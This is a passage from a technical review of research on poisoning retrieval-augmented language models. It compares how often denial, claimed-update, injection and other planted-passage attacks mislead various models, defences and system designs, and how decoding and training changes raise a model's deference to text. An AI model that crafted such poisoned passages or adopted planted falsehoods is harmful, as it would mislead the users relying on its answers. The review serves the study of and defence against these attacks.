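The single-sentence test also can hardly rank Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash against GPT-5.5, because scores are too close to the maximum. Claude followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time and Gemini 97.6%. Claude's score is also hard to reconcile with the resistance to poisoning that *Architecture Matters* notes in Claude-based systems, though the versions probably differ.

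Harder conflict tests separate the models better. When Jeripity Venkata had each model answer first and then showed it the contradicting sentence, the rates at which Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the sentence fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Testing famous subjects also separated the models. With the single sentence, Llama 4 Maverick's rate fell from 94.7% on the least-read subjects to 72.0% on the most-read, where the other four models stayed at 94% or above. A developer ranking current models would learn more from testing them on well-known facts than on a random sample.

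### What a denial adds

The plain-assertion and explicit-denial passages used for the correlation differ in many ways. The researchers also ran an ablation, which gives a cleaner comparison because they removed one element of their own passage at a time. They tested four models with the full denial passage and with a version that only asserted the wrong answer. The table shows averages over the three datasets.

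| Model | Assertion only | Full denial passage | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 70% | 90% | 19 points |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 67% | 86% | 18 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 55% | 74% | 19 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 40% | 52% | 12 points |

The denial raises every model's attack success rate (ASR) by a similar amount and doesn't change the order of the four models on any of the three datasets. The ASR measured with plain assertions would greatly underestimate the success of the denial attack, but it would still identify the most and least vulnerable of the four models.

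The denial attack worked better when the passage named the right answer, although naming it might have been expected to help the model remember it. The full passage averaged 79% on Natural Questions, against 71% for a version that kept the correction but left out the right answer. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that naming the answer ties the rejection to what the model would otherwise have said. The ablation did not include GPT-5.5, the model on which the denial attack performs worst.

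### GPT-5.5 and the claimed update

Plain false assertions succeed against GPT-5.5 41% of the time. Denials and fabricated authority succeed about as often, at 40% and 38%, but claimed updates succeed 79% of the time. Against GPT-4o, plain assertions succeed 34% of the time, only seven points less than against GPT-5.5, but claimed updates succeed just 46% of the time. A test of plain falsehoods would therefore give little warning of the 33-point gap between the two models on claimed updates.

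Retrieval cannot explain this difference. With b close to zero, a model's ASR is roughly r × a, the retrieval rate times the rate at which the model then gives the target answer. The ratio between a model's scores on two attacks is then

ASR(update) / ASR(plain) = [r(update) / r(plain)] × [a(update) / a(plain)]

The first bracket is the same for every model if they share a retriever and a set of questions. The ratio is 1.9 for GPT-5.5, 1.3 for GPT-4o and 1.15 for Mistral-7B. Update passages may be easier to retrieve than plain ones, but that would raise all three ratios by the same factor, so the differences between the ratios must come from how the models respond to the text.

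Zhurekbay and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. When a passage calls the right answer false, a strong model can check the claim against what it learned in training. A claim that the answer is outdated is compatible with what the model learned, and a model whose training ended months ago has little else to check it against. Users would also want the model to accept a genuine update. If the explanation is right, GPT-5.5 should resist updates to facts that cannot change, such as a birthplace, better than updates to facts that can, but the published scores do not separate the two kinds of fact.

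Scoring could account for part of the 79%, since string matching counts an answer such as "23, though a recent source gives 24" as a success. But explicit denial passages also mention both figures, so they could lead to the same kind of answer, and that attack scored only 40% on GPT-5.5. Scoring alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between the two attacks.

GPT-5.5 only partly explains why plain assertion predicts the update attack less well. Excluding GPT-5.5 raises the correlation on HotpotQA from 0.52 to 0.85 but slightly lowers it on Natural Questions, from 0.43 to 0.38. On Natural Questions, LLaMA-3.1-8B is the second most vulnerable model to plain assertion but only the sixth most vulnerable to the update attack.

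GPT-5.2 has a different weakness, direct injection, which succeeded in 94% of cases. Plain assertion succeeded against it in 54%, and injection succeeded against GPT-5.5 in 55%. The two models differ by 39 points on injection, 13 on plain assertion and only 6 on updates. A newer version in the same family can therefore be much less vulnerable to one attack but about as vulnerable to another.

Small models are also vulnerable to passages that present a false answer as an update. *ToxicRAG* used passages that acknowledge the old answer, describe invented events that overturned it and cite several authorities for the new one. Against four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the attack success rate was 86% to 91% on Natural Questions, 74% to 80% on HotpotQA and 61% to 63% on MS-MARCO. The attack matched or beat CorruptRAG, AuthChain and the other baselines for every model and dataset, with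 a lead of up to 11 points.

These rates probably overstate the danger in a large collection. The main *ToxicRAG* experiment indexed only 115 to 127 clean passages for Natural Questions, whose full collection has 2.7 million, so the planted text had few passages to compete with for retrieval. The four models' rates are also too close to rank the models. The results show that update stories can work on models unlike GPT-5.5, but they add no evidence on whether following plain false statements predicts which models are most vulnerable to update stories.

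### Defences reorder the models

Zhurekbay and colleagues also tested six of the models with five published defences. Paraphrase rewords the question before retrieval. InstructRAG prompts the model to be sceptical of what it reads. TrustRAG removes passages that seem inconsistent with the others or with the model's knowledge. RobustRAG has the model answer from separate groups of passages, then takes a vote among the answers. AstuteRAG has the model reconcile the passages with its own knowledge before answering. The table gives the ASR of the denial attack, averaged over the three datasets.

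| Model | No defence | Paraphrase | InstructRAG | TrustRAG | RobustRAG | AstuteRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 90% | 81% | 87% | 56% | 24% | 79% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 86% | 78% | 79% | 51% | 26% | 48% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85% | 76% | 48% | 49% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-5 mini | 74% | 61% | 20% | 41% | 14% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 60% | 22% | 41% | 20% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 52% | 46% | 23% | 26% | 7% | 51% |

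Paraphrase and TrustRAG lower the attack's success rate but keep the models in nearly the same order, while AstuteRAG changes the order more. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2 are only four points apart without a defence, but with AstuteRAG the attack succeeds 64% of the time against GPT-5 mini and 8% against GPT-5.2. AstuteRAG barely helps DeepSeek-V4-flash, the least vulnerable of the six models without a defence.

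Testing a model's response to plain false assertions without a defence would not show how vulnerable it is to the denial attack with AstuteRAG. Across the six models, the correlation between the undefended plain-assertion score and the denial-attack score is 0.66 when the denial attack is also undefended, 0.83 with RobustRAG and −0.03 with AstuteRAG. Six models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. However, GPT-5.2 is the second most vulnerable of the six to plain assertion and by far the least vulnerable to the denial attack with AstuteRAG, a change too large for noise to explain.

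AstuteRAG relies on both the model's knowledge and how readily the model uses it, and an ordinary conflict test does not measure the two separately. This reliance may explain why AstuteRAG protects GPT-5.2 so well. Knowledge alone does not fully explain how well the defence works, because it barely helps DeepSeek-V4-flash even on questions the system had answered correctly.

A defence can also change which attack is more dangerous. Without one, injection succeeds against LLaMA-3.1-8B 87% of the time and denial 86%. With AstuteRAG, injection falls to 12%, but denial still succeeds 48% of the time. The denial passage gives the model a reason to discount its own answer, which may weaken a defence that has the model consult that answer.

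Some of these figures probably make the defences look worse than they are. When Dahal and Xiong added their version of TrustRAG to the one-passage HotpotQA test, the string count stayed at 60, but the number of answers the judging model marked as endorsements fell from 35 to 11.

On Natural Questions, the scoring rule changed which defence looked better. String matching counted 46 successful attacks against TrustRAG and 42 against an adaptation of RobustRAG, while the judge counted 7 and 20. The large differences between models under AstuteRAG may remain under a stricter score, but the smaller differences between defences may not.

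### GPT-5 mini and the effect of abstaining

*Needle-in-RAG*, which traces wrong answers back to the planted text, reports very different figures for one of the same models. It classifies each response as an abstention, the planted answer or some other answer. The table compares the share of planted answers under the PoisonedRAG attack, when the attacker does not know the retriever, with the plain-assertion scores of Zhurekbay and colleagues.

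| Model and dataset | Planted answer in *Needle-in-RAG* | ASR in Zhurekbay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, Natural Questions | 48% | 49% |
| GPT-4o mini, MS-MARCO | 32% | 40% |
| GPT-5 mini, Natural Questions | 6% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, MS-MARCO | 10% | 37% |

The studies' results are roughly similar for GPT-4o mini but very different for GPT-5 mini. In *Needle-in-RAG*, GPT-5 mini abstained on 88% to 97% of questions, depending on the attack and dataset, whereas in the other study it was about as vulnerable as GPT-4o mini.

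Differences in scoring may explain some of the gap. If a model declines to answer but mentions the planted claim, string matching counts the attack as a success, while the three-way scheme could count the response as an abstention. For this to explain the whole gap on Natural Questions, GPT-5 mini would have had to respond this way on about 44% of questions. GPT-4o mini's results make that less likely, because it abstained on nearly half of the same questions in *Needle-in-RAG* and still scored almost the same in both studies.

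The choice of questions may matter more. Zhurekbay and colleagues kept only questions that the system answered correctly from clean text, which would exclude those on which a cautious model abstains even without an attack. The prompts may also differ in how readily they let the model say it doesn't know. Zhurekbay and colleagues do not print their answering prompt, so the cause remains unclear. Running GPT-5 mini with both prompts on the same questions would probably settle it.

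GPT-5 mini's vulnerability to plain falsehoods depends heavily on the set-up. Its adoption rate could place it in the middle of a ranking in one set-up and at the very bottom in another.

An attack can also do harm without raising its ASR, because the model may abstain instead of giving the planted answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) altered passages after retrieval and measured harm and ASR separately. With one altered passage, the model was fooled 35.7% of the time but gave the planted answer only 10.8% of the time. With three, it was fooled 72.0% of the time but gave the planted answer 15.2% of the time, down from 23.5% with two. The paper attributes this drop to models committing to fewer answers of any kind when their whole context is corrupted. A ranking by lost accuracy could therefore differ from a ranking by ASR.

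The ranking of models in *Needle-in-RAG* is quite stable across its five attacks. Calculated from the published rates for six models, the PoisonedRAG results correlate with those for the other four attacks at 0.90 to 0.93 on Natural Questions and 0.75 to 0.99 on MS-MARCO. Much of this agreement comes from the two GPT models, which had the lowest rates in nearly every case. The attacks also differ mainly in how they get their passages retrieved, so the results show that the ranking can hold across retrieval methods but provide little evidence about whether it would hold for a different kind of claim. They are therefore not clearly better support for a general readiness to follow passages than the DenialRAG data.

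### Fact-checking systems and reasoning models

Fact-checking is a useful contrast because the system usually finds good evidence alongside the planted text. *ADMIT* tested five attacks on systems that judge whether a claim is supported or refuted. An attack counted as successful only if it reversed the verdict, so an answer of "not enough information" counted as resistance. The table gives the results for LLaMA-3.3-70B and the range across all three models compared. The attacks used one planted passage, and the results are averaged over four datasets.

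| Attack | LLaMA-3.3-70B | Range across the three models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 40% | 14–40% |
| PoisonedRAG | 47% | 27–47% |
| CorruptRAG | 45% | 35–48% |
| ADMIT | 53% | 38–53% |

The three models rank in the same order under PoisonedRAG, prompt injection and ADMIT. Under CorruptRAG the top two swap places, but the three-point gap between them is within the margin of error. With so few models this is weak evidence, though it agrees with the finding that a model's readiness to follow plain assertions is a better predictor of whether it follows other persuasive claims than of whether it follows updates.

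Injection was the weakest of these four attacks on all three models. In the DenialRAG experiments, however, it was more effective than plain assertion on six of eight models. The two studies used different injected text and different tasks. Calling a model "vulnerable to injection" is therefore too broad, and a correlation with one injection attack may not hold for another.

*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested an attack that needs two planted documents to work together, and measured unsafe output as well as attack success. Across 15 scenarios, the success rate ranged from 46.7% for GPT-5.3 to 93.3% for Llama 4. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, however, a Llama 4 model was the most resistant of five to a false sentence about a famous subject. The two studies may have used different versions of Llama 4, and 15 scenarios is a small sample, but the comparison is a reason not to use a test of false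 claims to predict vulnerability to attacks with a different aim.

Reasoning before answering does not seem to protect models from poisoned retrieval. With true evidence in the context, *ADMIT* succeeded in 67% of cases against reasoning models, 65% against commercial models and 80% against open ones. The groups contain different models, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. A fairer test would run one model with and without reasoning on the same planted passages, and measure how often it adopts plain false statements in each mode.

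## How the rest of the retrieval system changes the outcome

The same model can be much easier to mislead in one retrieval system than in another. In *Architecture Matters*, one planted document per question succeeded 82% of the time in an ordinary RAG system and 24% in a system of a different design, although GPT-5 mini wrote the answers in both. When Zhurekbay and colleagues kept the system fixed and changed the model, a similar attack succeeded between 46% and 84% of the time. The two studies used different questions and scoring, so this comparison is rough, but the choice of system can matter as much as the choice of model.

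### Whether the retriever returns the planted passage

A conflict test skips retrieval, but retrieval can greatly change an attack's result. *Architecture Matters* compared two attacks that promoted the same wrong answers. One used a plain encyclopedia-style passage that was not written to be easy to retrieve. The other, the claimed-update attack CorruptRAG, used a passage that closely matched the question. The ordinary system retrieved the plain passage for about 61.5% of questions and the CorruptRAG passage for nearly all.

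The plain passage had an attack success rate (ASR) of 52.1% when the system retrieved it, but 32.8% over all questions. A forecast that assumed perfect retrieval would therefore have been 19 points too high. CorruptRAG's ASR over all questions was 83.0%, about 50 points above the plain passage's. On questions where the system retrieved both passages, CorruptRAG's ASR was 32 points higher, so its better retrieval accounts for the remaining 18 points or so.

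The size of the collection can also affect retrieval. In *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026), a single false rule reached the model for about 85% of prompts. That rule made up 1.6% of the collection, which implies a total of only about 60 rules. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* cites a reproduction of PoisonedRAG in which the attack weakened as the collection grew from tens of documents to over a thousand. However, a large collection alone is poor protection, since the original PoisonedRAG attack worked in a collection of millions of texts.

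Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, tested all 432 combinations of two question sets, three retrievers, three retrieval depths, three arrangements of clean and poisoned databases, four ways of splitting documents and two models. They used regression to estimate the average effect of each choice. The table gives three of these effects in percentage points. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the query, a dense retriever compares vectors, and a graph retriever follows links between related documents.

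| Change | ASR | Correct answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout | +16.9 | −8.8 | −8.0 |
| Graph retriever instead of BM25 | −14.3 | +6.5 | +7.8 |
| Dense retriever instead of BM25 | −7.3 | +9.8 | −2.5 |

The choice of model affected ASR the most, followed closely by the graph retriever. Nearly half of the difference between the models arose because Llama 4 Scout abstained more often than gpt-oss-120b. A conflict test that forces the model to choose an answer would not detect this. Over half of the attacks that the graph retriever prevented ended in an abstention instead of a correct answer, so ASR alone overstates its benefit.

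These effects also depended on one another. The strongest interaction was between the question set and the retriever, with an average coefficient of 0.155, almost as large as the 0.169 for the choice of model. The interaction between the question set and the model averaged 0.070, so the gap between the two models changed with the questions, but gpt-oss-120b remained the more vulnerable model across the database arrangements. The study compared only two models, and a more similar pair would have made the choice of model look less important.

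### True passages beside the planted one

When an attacker plants a single passage, the model usually reads it alongside true ones. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* tested how the mix affects the answer. Each model read three passages, with instructions to choose the most reliable information if they conflicted. The table shows how often each model abandoned a correct answer it had given without any passages.

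| False passages | GPT-4o | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| 1 of 3 | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| 2 of 3 | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| 3 of 3 | 56.8% | 56.3% |

Both models abandoned many correct answers even when no passage was deliberately false. Replacing all three clean passages with false ones raised the share abandoned by only 19 points for GPT-4o and 15 for LLaMA. The clean passages came from an automatic search of Wikipedia, so some may have been incomplete or irrelevant.

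GPT-4o and LLaMA look equally vulnerable when every passage is false, but LLaMA seems more vulnerable when only some are. With two false passages out of three, the share of its correct answers that LLaMA abandoned was 12 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's. If the difference is real, any ranking based on wholly false contexts would miss it. But the comparison covers only 74 questions for GPT-4o and about 48 for LLaMA, so a gap of that size could easily be chance.

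The mix of true and false passages can change a model's answer to an individual question. In one published example, a model correctly named Donald Rumsfeld when two of the three passages were false, but switched to Donald Trump when all three were. In another, two false passages were enough to change a model's answer for the number of neurons in the human brain from 86 billion to 97 billion.

*RAGSTRESS* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) reports a larger test of five models on 700 multiple-choice questions about academic subjects. For each question, the collection held one correct article and 12 damaged versions, and filters controlled which versions the retriever could return. Some damaged versions replaced the right answer with a wrong one, some kept the right answer but added a statement that contradicted it, and the rest had numerical typos or irrelevant sentences. In the mixed condition, the retriever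 could return any version, and about 79% of the texts it returned were damaged. The table gives each model's accuracy.

| Model | No retrieval | Mixed collection | Answer replaced | Contradiction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 95.0% | 74.7% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 82.4% | 52.2% | 51.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 91.3% | 50.4% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 81.6% | 29.9% | 42.1% |
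| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 74.7% | 27.2% | 31.7% |

Every model scored at least 98.6% when given only correct articles, so a test on a clean collection would not have revealed these differences. A test of the models' knowledge would not have revealed them either, because Qwen answered more questions than Opus without retrieval but was 45 points less accurate when the articles gave wrong answers.

Yang and colleagues warn that systems may rank differently on a mixed collection than on the worst kind of damage. In their averages, however, only Sonnet and DeepSeek change places, and their scores are within two points of each other when the articles give wrong answers. The rank correlation between the "mixed" and "answer replaced" columns, calculated from the table, is 0.9. Two random orderings of five models would agree at least that well only about 4% of the time. Accuracy without retrieval has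 a correlation of 0.2 with accuracy on the mixed collection. These results support the view that a simple test with false passages can rank models, even though it greatly overestimates how many errors they will make when true passages are also present.

However, the mixed collection was much milder than a poisoning attack. Only one of the four kinds of damage removed the right answer, so if the four kinds were equally common among the retrieved texts, about 20% of those texts would have lacked it. The test also measured accuracy, so a wrong answer did not have to match the one in the damaged article. Claude 3 Haiku wrote all the damaged versions, which may have affected the two Claude models differently from the others.

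Genuine passages can help an attack. Dahal and Xiong tested planted passages that produced the target answer only when the model combined them with a genuine passage. Removing either passage made the target answer disappear. They present this as a way to study how models combine evidence, not as a stronger attack. A conflict test that supplied only the planted passage would wrongly classify it as harmless.

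A forecast therefore needs a separate adoption rate for each mix of passages. Suppose the system retrieves k passages. Let q_j be the share of targeted questions for which j of them are planted, and a_j the rate at which the model then gives the target answer. The ASR is

ASR = q_0·a_0 + q_1·a_1 + … + q_k·a_k

As an invented example, suppose an attack gets no planted passage retrieved for 10% of questions, one for 70% and two for 20%. If the model gives the target answer in 2%, 40% and 70% of those cases respectively, the ASR is about 42%. Suppose the same model adopts the false answer 90% of the time in a conflict test with only false text. Multiplying that rate by the 90% of questions with at least one planted passage retrieved gives a forecast of 81%, almost twice the ASR. The same error is possible whenever the test leaves out true passages that the system would supply.

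### When the prompt forbids the model's own knowledge

Many RAG systems tell the model to answer only from the retrieved text. *In RAG We Trust?* tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B with this instruction, plus one to reply "Not enough information" when the text did not contain the answer. When the three passages were true but irrelevant, the model abstained in all 147 runs, although it answered 83.7% of the same questions correctly when it had no passages and a prompt that let it use its own knowledge.

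With clean retrieval, the model was 77.6% accurate, about six points lower than without retrieval. The losses came on questions for which retrieval missed the relevant text. For example, the model correctly named the San Francisco 49ers as Colin Kaepernick's team without passages, but with retrieved passages it said it did not have enough information. The six-point gap is uncertain because the two prompts differed and the study used only 37 distinct questions. The model abstained every time the passages were irrelevant, and that result is harder to dismiss because it knew most of the answers.

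An adoption rate measured under such an instruction may therefore reflect obedience more than a readiness to believe the passage. A model that obeys can't use its own knowledge, so it must either repeat the passage or abstain. It could then look more vulnerable than a model that ignores the restriction and answers from memory. Their order might change in a system that lets both models question the text. Similarly, in Huang and colleagues' tests, two models that had looked equally easy to mislead differed once they were given a warning.

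The instruction to use only the retrieved passages may not fully explain why models follow false ones. Jeripity Venkata cites work by Cheng and colleagues (2024) in which six models failed to use answers they had learned in training in over 60% of cases when the prompt contained a passage, even an irrelevant one. To separate the effect of the instruction from that of the passages, a tester could give a model the same false passages under two instructions, one restricting it to the passages and one also allowing it to use what it learned in training. If the model adopted fewer false claims under the second instruction, the difference would show how much of the original score depended on the restriction.

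A restrictive instruction can also limit what the attacker achieves. *In RAG We Trust?* reports that the model abstained more often as more of the retrieved passages became false, and its abstention rate reached 62.9% when all three were false. But in 57.6% of the responses that repeated an altered value, the model also declined to commit to an answer, so whether these responses count as adopting the falsehood depends on the scoring rule.

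### Four designs with the same model

*Architecture Matters* compared four system designs that handled evidence differently but used the same model, GPT-5 mini. The tests used 921 questions from Natural Questions and a collection of about 2.7 million passages.

- The ordinary design retrieves ten passages once and answers from them.
- The agentic design lets the model decide when to search, reword its searches and read particular documents again.
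- The debate design gives each of ten passages to a separate copy of the model. The copies discuss their answers, and another copy writes the final one.
- The recursive design collects about 2,600 passages on the topic. The model writes code to search and compare them, and calls further copies of itself to read selected parts.

The table's two ASR columns cover only questions that each design answered correctly from a clean collection. The plain-passage column is also limited to cases where the planted passage reached the system. The last column covers all 921 questions and counts responses that gave a wrong answer, whether firmly or with some doubt.

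| Design | Accuracy, clean collection | ASR, plain passage | ASR, CorruptRAG | Wrong answers under CorruptRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% | 72.6% |
| Agentic | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% | 29.3% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% | 1.5% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% | 29.2% |

The plain passage succeeded about three times as often in the ordinary design as in the agentic one, even though both used GPT-5 mini and the comparison excludes retrieval failures. How often a model adopts a retrieved falsehood therefore depends on the system around it. Testing the model with a single passage could not have predicted both results.

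Resistance to a plain false passage also would not have predicted how the designs compared under CorruptRAG. The agentic and recursive designs resisted the plain passage about equally well, but CorruptRAG succeeded against the agentic design in 43.8% of cases and against the recursive one in 24.4%. Much of this gap seems to come from hedging, since the agentic design gave more than one answer without choosing in 18.2% of cases, compared with 1.5% for the recursive design. The two designs committed to a wrong answer almost equally often, so the recursive design's advantage nearly disappears if hedged answers don't count as successful attacks.

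CorruptRAG still succeeded on about a quarter of the questions that the recursive design could otherwise answer. *Architecture Matters* offers two explanations for why the design is relatively resistant. One is dilution, because the planted passage is one of about 2,600 instead of one of ten. The other is that searching and comparing the evidence in steps helps the model detect claims that conflict with the rest. The paper argues that dilution isn't the full explanation, because the recursive design encountered the plain passage more often than the ordinary one did (94.5% of the time, against 61.5%) but was still more resistant. This is weak evidence, because a passage can reach the system more often and still be greatly outnumbered.

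The agentic design's result suggests that a system doesn't need thousands of passages to resist a plain falsehood. But the agentic design may still have read more true passages than the ordinary design, because it could search repeatedly. A better test would give the same passages to a recursive system and a non-recursive one. That is difficult with GPT-5 mini, because about 90% of the recursive design's collections were too long for it to read at once. A model with a longer context window could make the test possible.

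The debate results are weak evidence about debate in general, because the version tested differed from the original system in several ways and failed to settle on an answer for 41.4% of questions even with a clean collection. The experiment also used only one model, so it cannot show whether the ranking of models changes with the system's design. Zhurekbay and colleagues found that the ranking did change with the AstuteRAG defence.

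The same experiment provides better evidence on whether adoption can rank questions by vulnerability. Both attacks promoted the same wrong answer to each question, so the published counts show whether CorruptRAG was more likely to succeed where the plain passage had already worked. The table gives percentages calculated from those counts.

| Design | CorruptRAG success where the plain passage succeeded | CorruptRAG success where the plain passage failed |
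|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 76% |
| Agentic | 89% | 40% |
| Debate | 60% | 48% |
| Recursive | 66% | 18% |

In every design, CorruptRAG was more likely to succeed on questions where the plain passage had succeeded. The recursive design gives the clearest comparison because it nearly always retrieved the plain passage. In the other designs, the plain passage sometimes failed only because the retriever missed it. Part of the pattern may come from questions that the system answered badly without any attack. Still, testing with the plain passage seems to identify many of the questions most vulnerable to a more persuasive falsehood. It cannot identify the safe questions in an ordinary system, where CorruptRAG succeeded on three-quarters of the questions where the plain passage had failed.

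CorruptRAG succeeded in all four designs on 119 questions and in none on 114. The median length of the correct answer was 15 characters for the questions where it always succeeded and 56 for those where it always failed. Names, dates and numbers may be easier to replace with a believable falsehood than longer explanations, though the experiment did not test this.

### What a counterfactual test has to copy

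For an adoption rate to help forecast the ASR of a particular system, the test has to match that system in several respects.

1. The tester should run the system's own retriever on its own collection and record how many planted and true passages it returns. The model should then read those same sets of passages, in the same order.
2. The prompt should match the deployed one, including any rule about answering only from the passages, using outside knowledge or abstaining.
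3. The test should include every step that processes the evidence, such as repeated searches, debate and defences.
4. The task should be the same. Sun and colleagues found that conflicting passages had little effect on tasks that required little knowledge but did substantial harm on tasks that depended on it.
5. The questions and false claims should resemble those an attacker would choose, including claimed updates as well as plain assertions.
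6. The scoring should separate planted answers, other wrong answers, hedged answers and abstentions. The same questions should also go through the system with a clean collection, to show which errors occur without an attack.

The tester also has to check that the altered passages became false. *In RAG We Trust?* used software to change a number in all three passages, but the software changed all three in only 6% of cases. It usually failed because a passage had no suitable number. An earlier version of the study had the opposite problem because its supposedly clean baseline contained one altered passage.

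A test that meets all these conditions is almost a full poisoning experiment, so it loses much of the convenience of a simple conflict test. It can still save work when a developer is choosing between models for an ordinary RAG system, because the retriever runs only once and every model can read the same stored passages. This shortcut does not work for an agentic system, where each model chooses its own searches and may find different evidence.

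## Does making a model defer to evidence make it easier to poison?

Developers can make a model follow passages more closely by changing its decoding method, training data or prompt. If a single readiness to follow passages governs both useful and false adoption, each of these changes should raise both rates. Most of the studies below do not check the model's closed-book answer to each question. They mostly report accuracy with true passages and with false ones, which only approximates the two rates.

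### Context-aware decoding

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, which makes a model rely more on a passage without retraining it. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities. Context-aware decoding runs the model with the passage and without it, then combines the two scores:

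adjusted score(y) = (1 + α) × logit(y | c, x) − α × logit(y | x)

Here y is a possible next token, c is the passage, x is the question and α sets the strength of the adjustment. When α is 0, the model answers as usual. In terms of probabilities, the adjusted chance of y is proportional to

p(y | c, x) × [p(y | c, x) / p(y | x)]^α

The ratio in brackets is large for tokens that the passage made more likely, so the method favours them.

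In one of the paper's examples, LLaMA was given a passage stating that Argentina had won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but it still answered "two" when asked how many times Argentina had won. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model assigns "two" a 90% chance and "three" a 10% chance without the passage, and that the passage changes these to 60% and 40%. With α at 1, the weight for "three" is 0.4² / 0.1 = 1.6 and the weight for "two" is 0.6² / 0.9 = 0.4, so the chance of "three" becomes 1.6 / 2.0, or 80%, and the model now gives the right answer.

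If an attacker plants a passage that adds a fourth win and raises the chance of "four" from 10% to 40%, the same calculation also gives "four" an 80% chance. A negative α would weaken both passages equally. At −0.5, the chance of the passage's answer, "three" or "four", falls from 40% to 21%.

The effect is easier to see in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of the passage's answer divided by the chance of the model's own. If L₀ is the log-odds without the passage and L₁ the log-odds with it, the adjusted value is

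L₀ + (1 + α)(L₁ − L₀)

So the method multiplies the passage's pull by 1 + α. When α is 1, a passage needs only half as much pull to overturn the model's answer, which helps a planted passage as much as a true one. If true passages pull harder than false ones, they still do after the adjustment, but the method doesn't identify which passages are true.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on Natural Questions with the original passages and with passages altered using Longpre and colleagues' entity substitution. The table shows how often four of their eight models gave an answer that exactly matched the one in the passage.

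| Model | True passage, ordinary | True passage, adjusted | Altered passage, ordinary | Altered passage, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B | 29.2% | 32.2% | 18.8% | 36.9% |
| GPT-Neo-20B | 22.8% | 32.1% | 16.1% | 36.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 23.8% | 34.0% | 9.6% | 37.7% |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 85.5% | 82.5% | 73.0% | 77.1% |

LLaMA-30B gained 10 points with true passages and 28 with altered ones. All eight models gained more with altered passages, probably because they could already produce some of the answers in the true ones. These models are several generations old, so the direction of the change matters more than its size.

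The method does not always increase deference. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* reports that the method lowered Llama-3.1-8B's rate of giving the passage's answer from 49.0% to 38.1% on simple questions with altered facts. A developer who wants more deference, or worries about it, has to measure how often the model adopts the passage's answer after the change.

### Training on altered passages

Developers can also train a model to defer by collecting passages that contradict what models know and rewarding the model for giving the passage's answer. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) gives results for one such method, Context-DPO, which trains a model to prefer answers grounded in the passage. The tests used ConFiQA, a set of questions whose passages contain one or more counterfactual claims.

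After this training, Llama-3.1-8B gave the passage's answer on 76.7% of simple questions, up from 49.0%, and on 67.7% of questions with several altered facts, up from 22.5%. Without a passage, it had given those answers only 1% to 2% of the time, so the score mostly counts claims that the model would not have made unaided. The training changed Qwen3-8B's scores by less than half a point.

*Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) supplies 99,094 training passages for the same purpose. In each, software replaced the answer with another name, date, place or number of the same type. In one, the Virgin Mary appears at Lourdes to Kiyomori instead of Bernadette Soubirous, and the model should answer "Kiyomori". Some replacements are absurd, such as a birthplace in "Amritsar, Illinois". The paper's quality check covered 200 passages from only one of the two source datasets, and tested whether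 the names had changed, not whether the text made sense. An AI agent carried out the research and drafted the paper under human supervision.

Training on a passage c and question q usually minimises

loss = −log p(the passage's answer | c, q)

The loss is lowest when the model assigns all its probability to the passage's answer, whether or not the passage is true. A report that Spain won the 2026 World Cup and a report that Kiyomori saw the Virgin Mary both contradict the model's memory, and in both cases the model is rewarded for giving the answer in the text. It can therefore get a perfect score by copying. To learn to reject false passages, it would also need examples in which rejecting the passage is right. A developer could build such examples from the original answers, which the dataset keeps, but the dataset's intended training target is always the altered answer.

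*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* trains a small program to recognise, from a model's activations, when a statement conflicts with the model's knowledge, then trains the model to pay more attention to such statements. Genuine updates and planted falsehoods would both set off this detector, so it can't distinguish them. A security system could instead use the same signal to request a second source.

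These results measure adoption of altered passages, not the success of poisoning attacks, and Ju and colleagues did not train a model on their data. Context-DPO raised Llama-3.1-8B's adoption on simple questions by 28 points. By the formula from earlier sections, the ASR should therefore rise by about 25 points if the retriever returned the planted passage 90% of the time and the attack otherwise resembled the test. The ASR has room to rise that much, because plain assertion had an ASR of 53% against the same model in Zhurekbay and colleagues' tests. Running that attack before and after Context-DPO training would test the forecast directly.

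### Making models trust their own knowledge

Making a model defer less to evidence should make it harder to poison but worse at accepting corrections. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?*, tested methods that aim to make models state what they already know more accurately. Some alter the model's activations, and others contrast probabilities from different layers or models.

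They measured context faithfulness with multi-step reasoning questions that come with edited facts. In one item, Stan Lee created the programme *WWE Velocity* and the official language of the United States is German. The model must name the official language of the country where the spouse of the programme's creator is a citizen. "German" counts as correct, although a model that answered "English" would have resisted a falsehood.

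The table gives results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. TruthfulQA is a test built around common misconceptions. The last column is for models that reasoned step by step.

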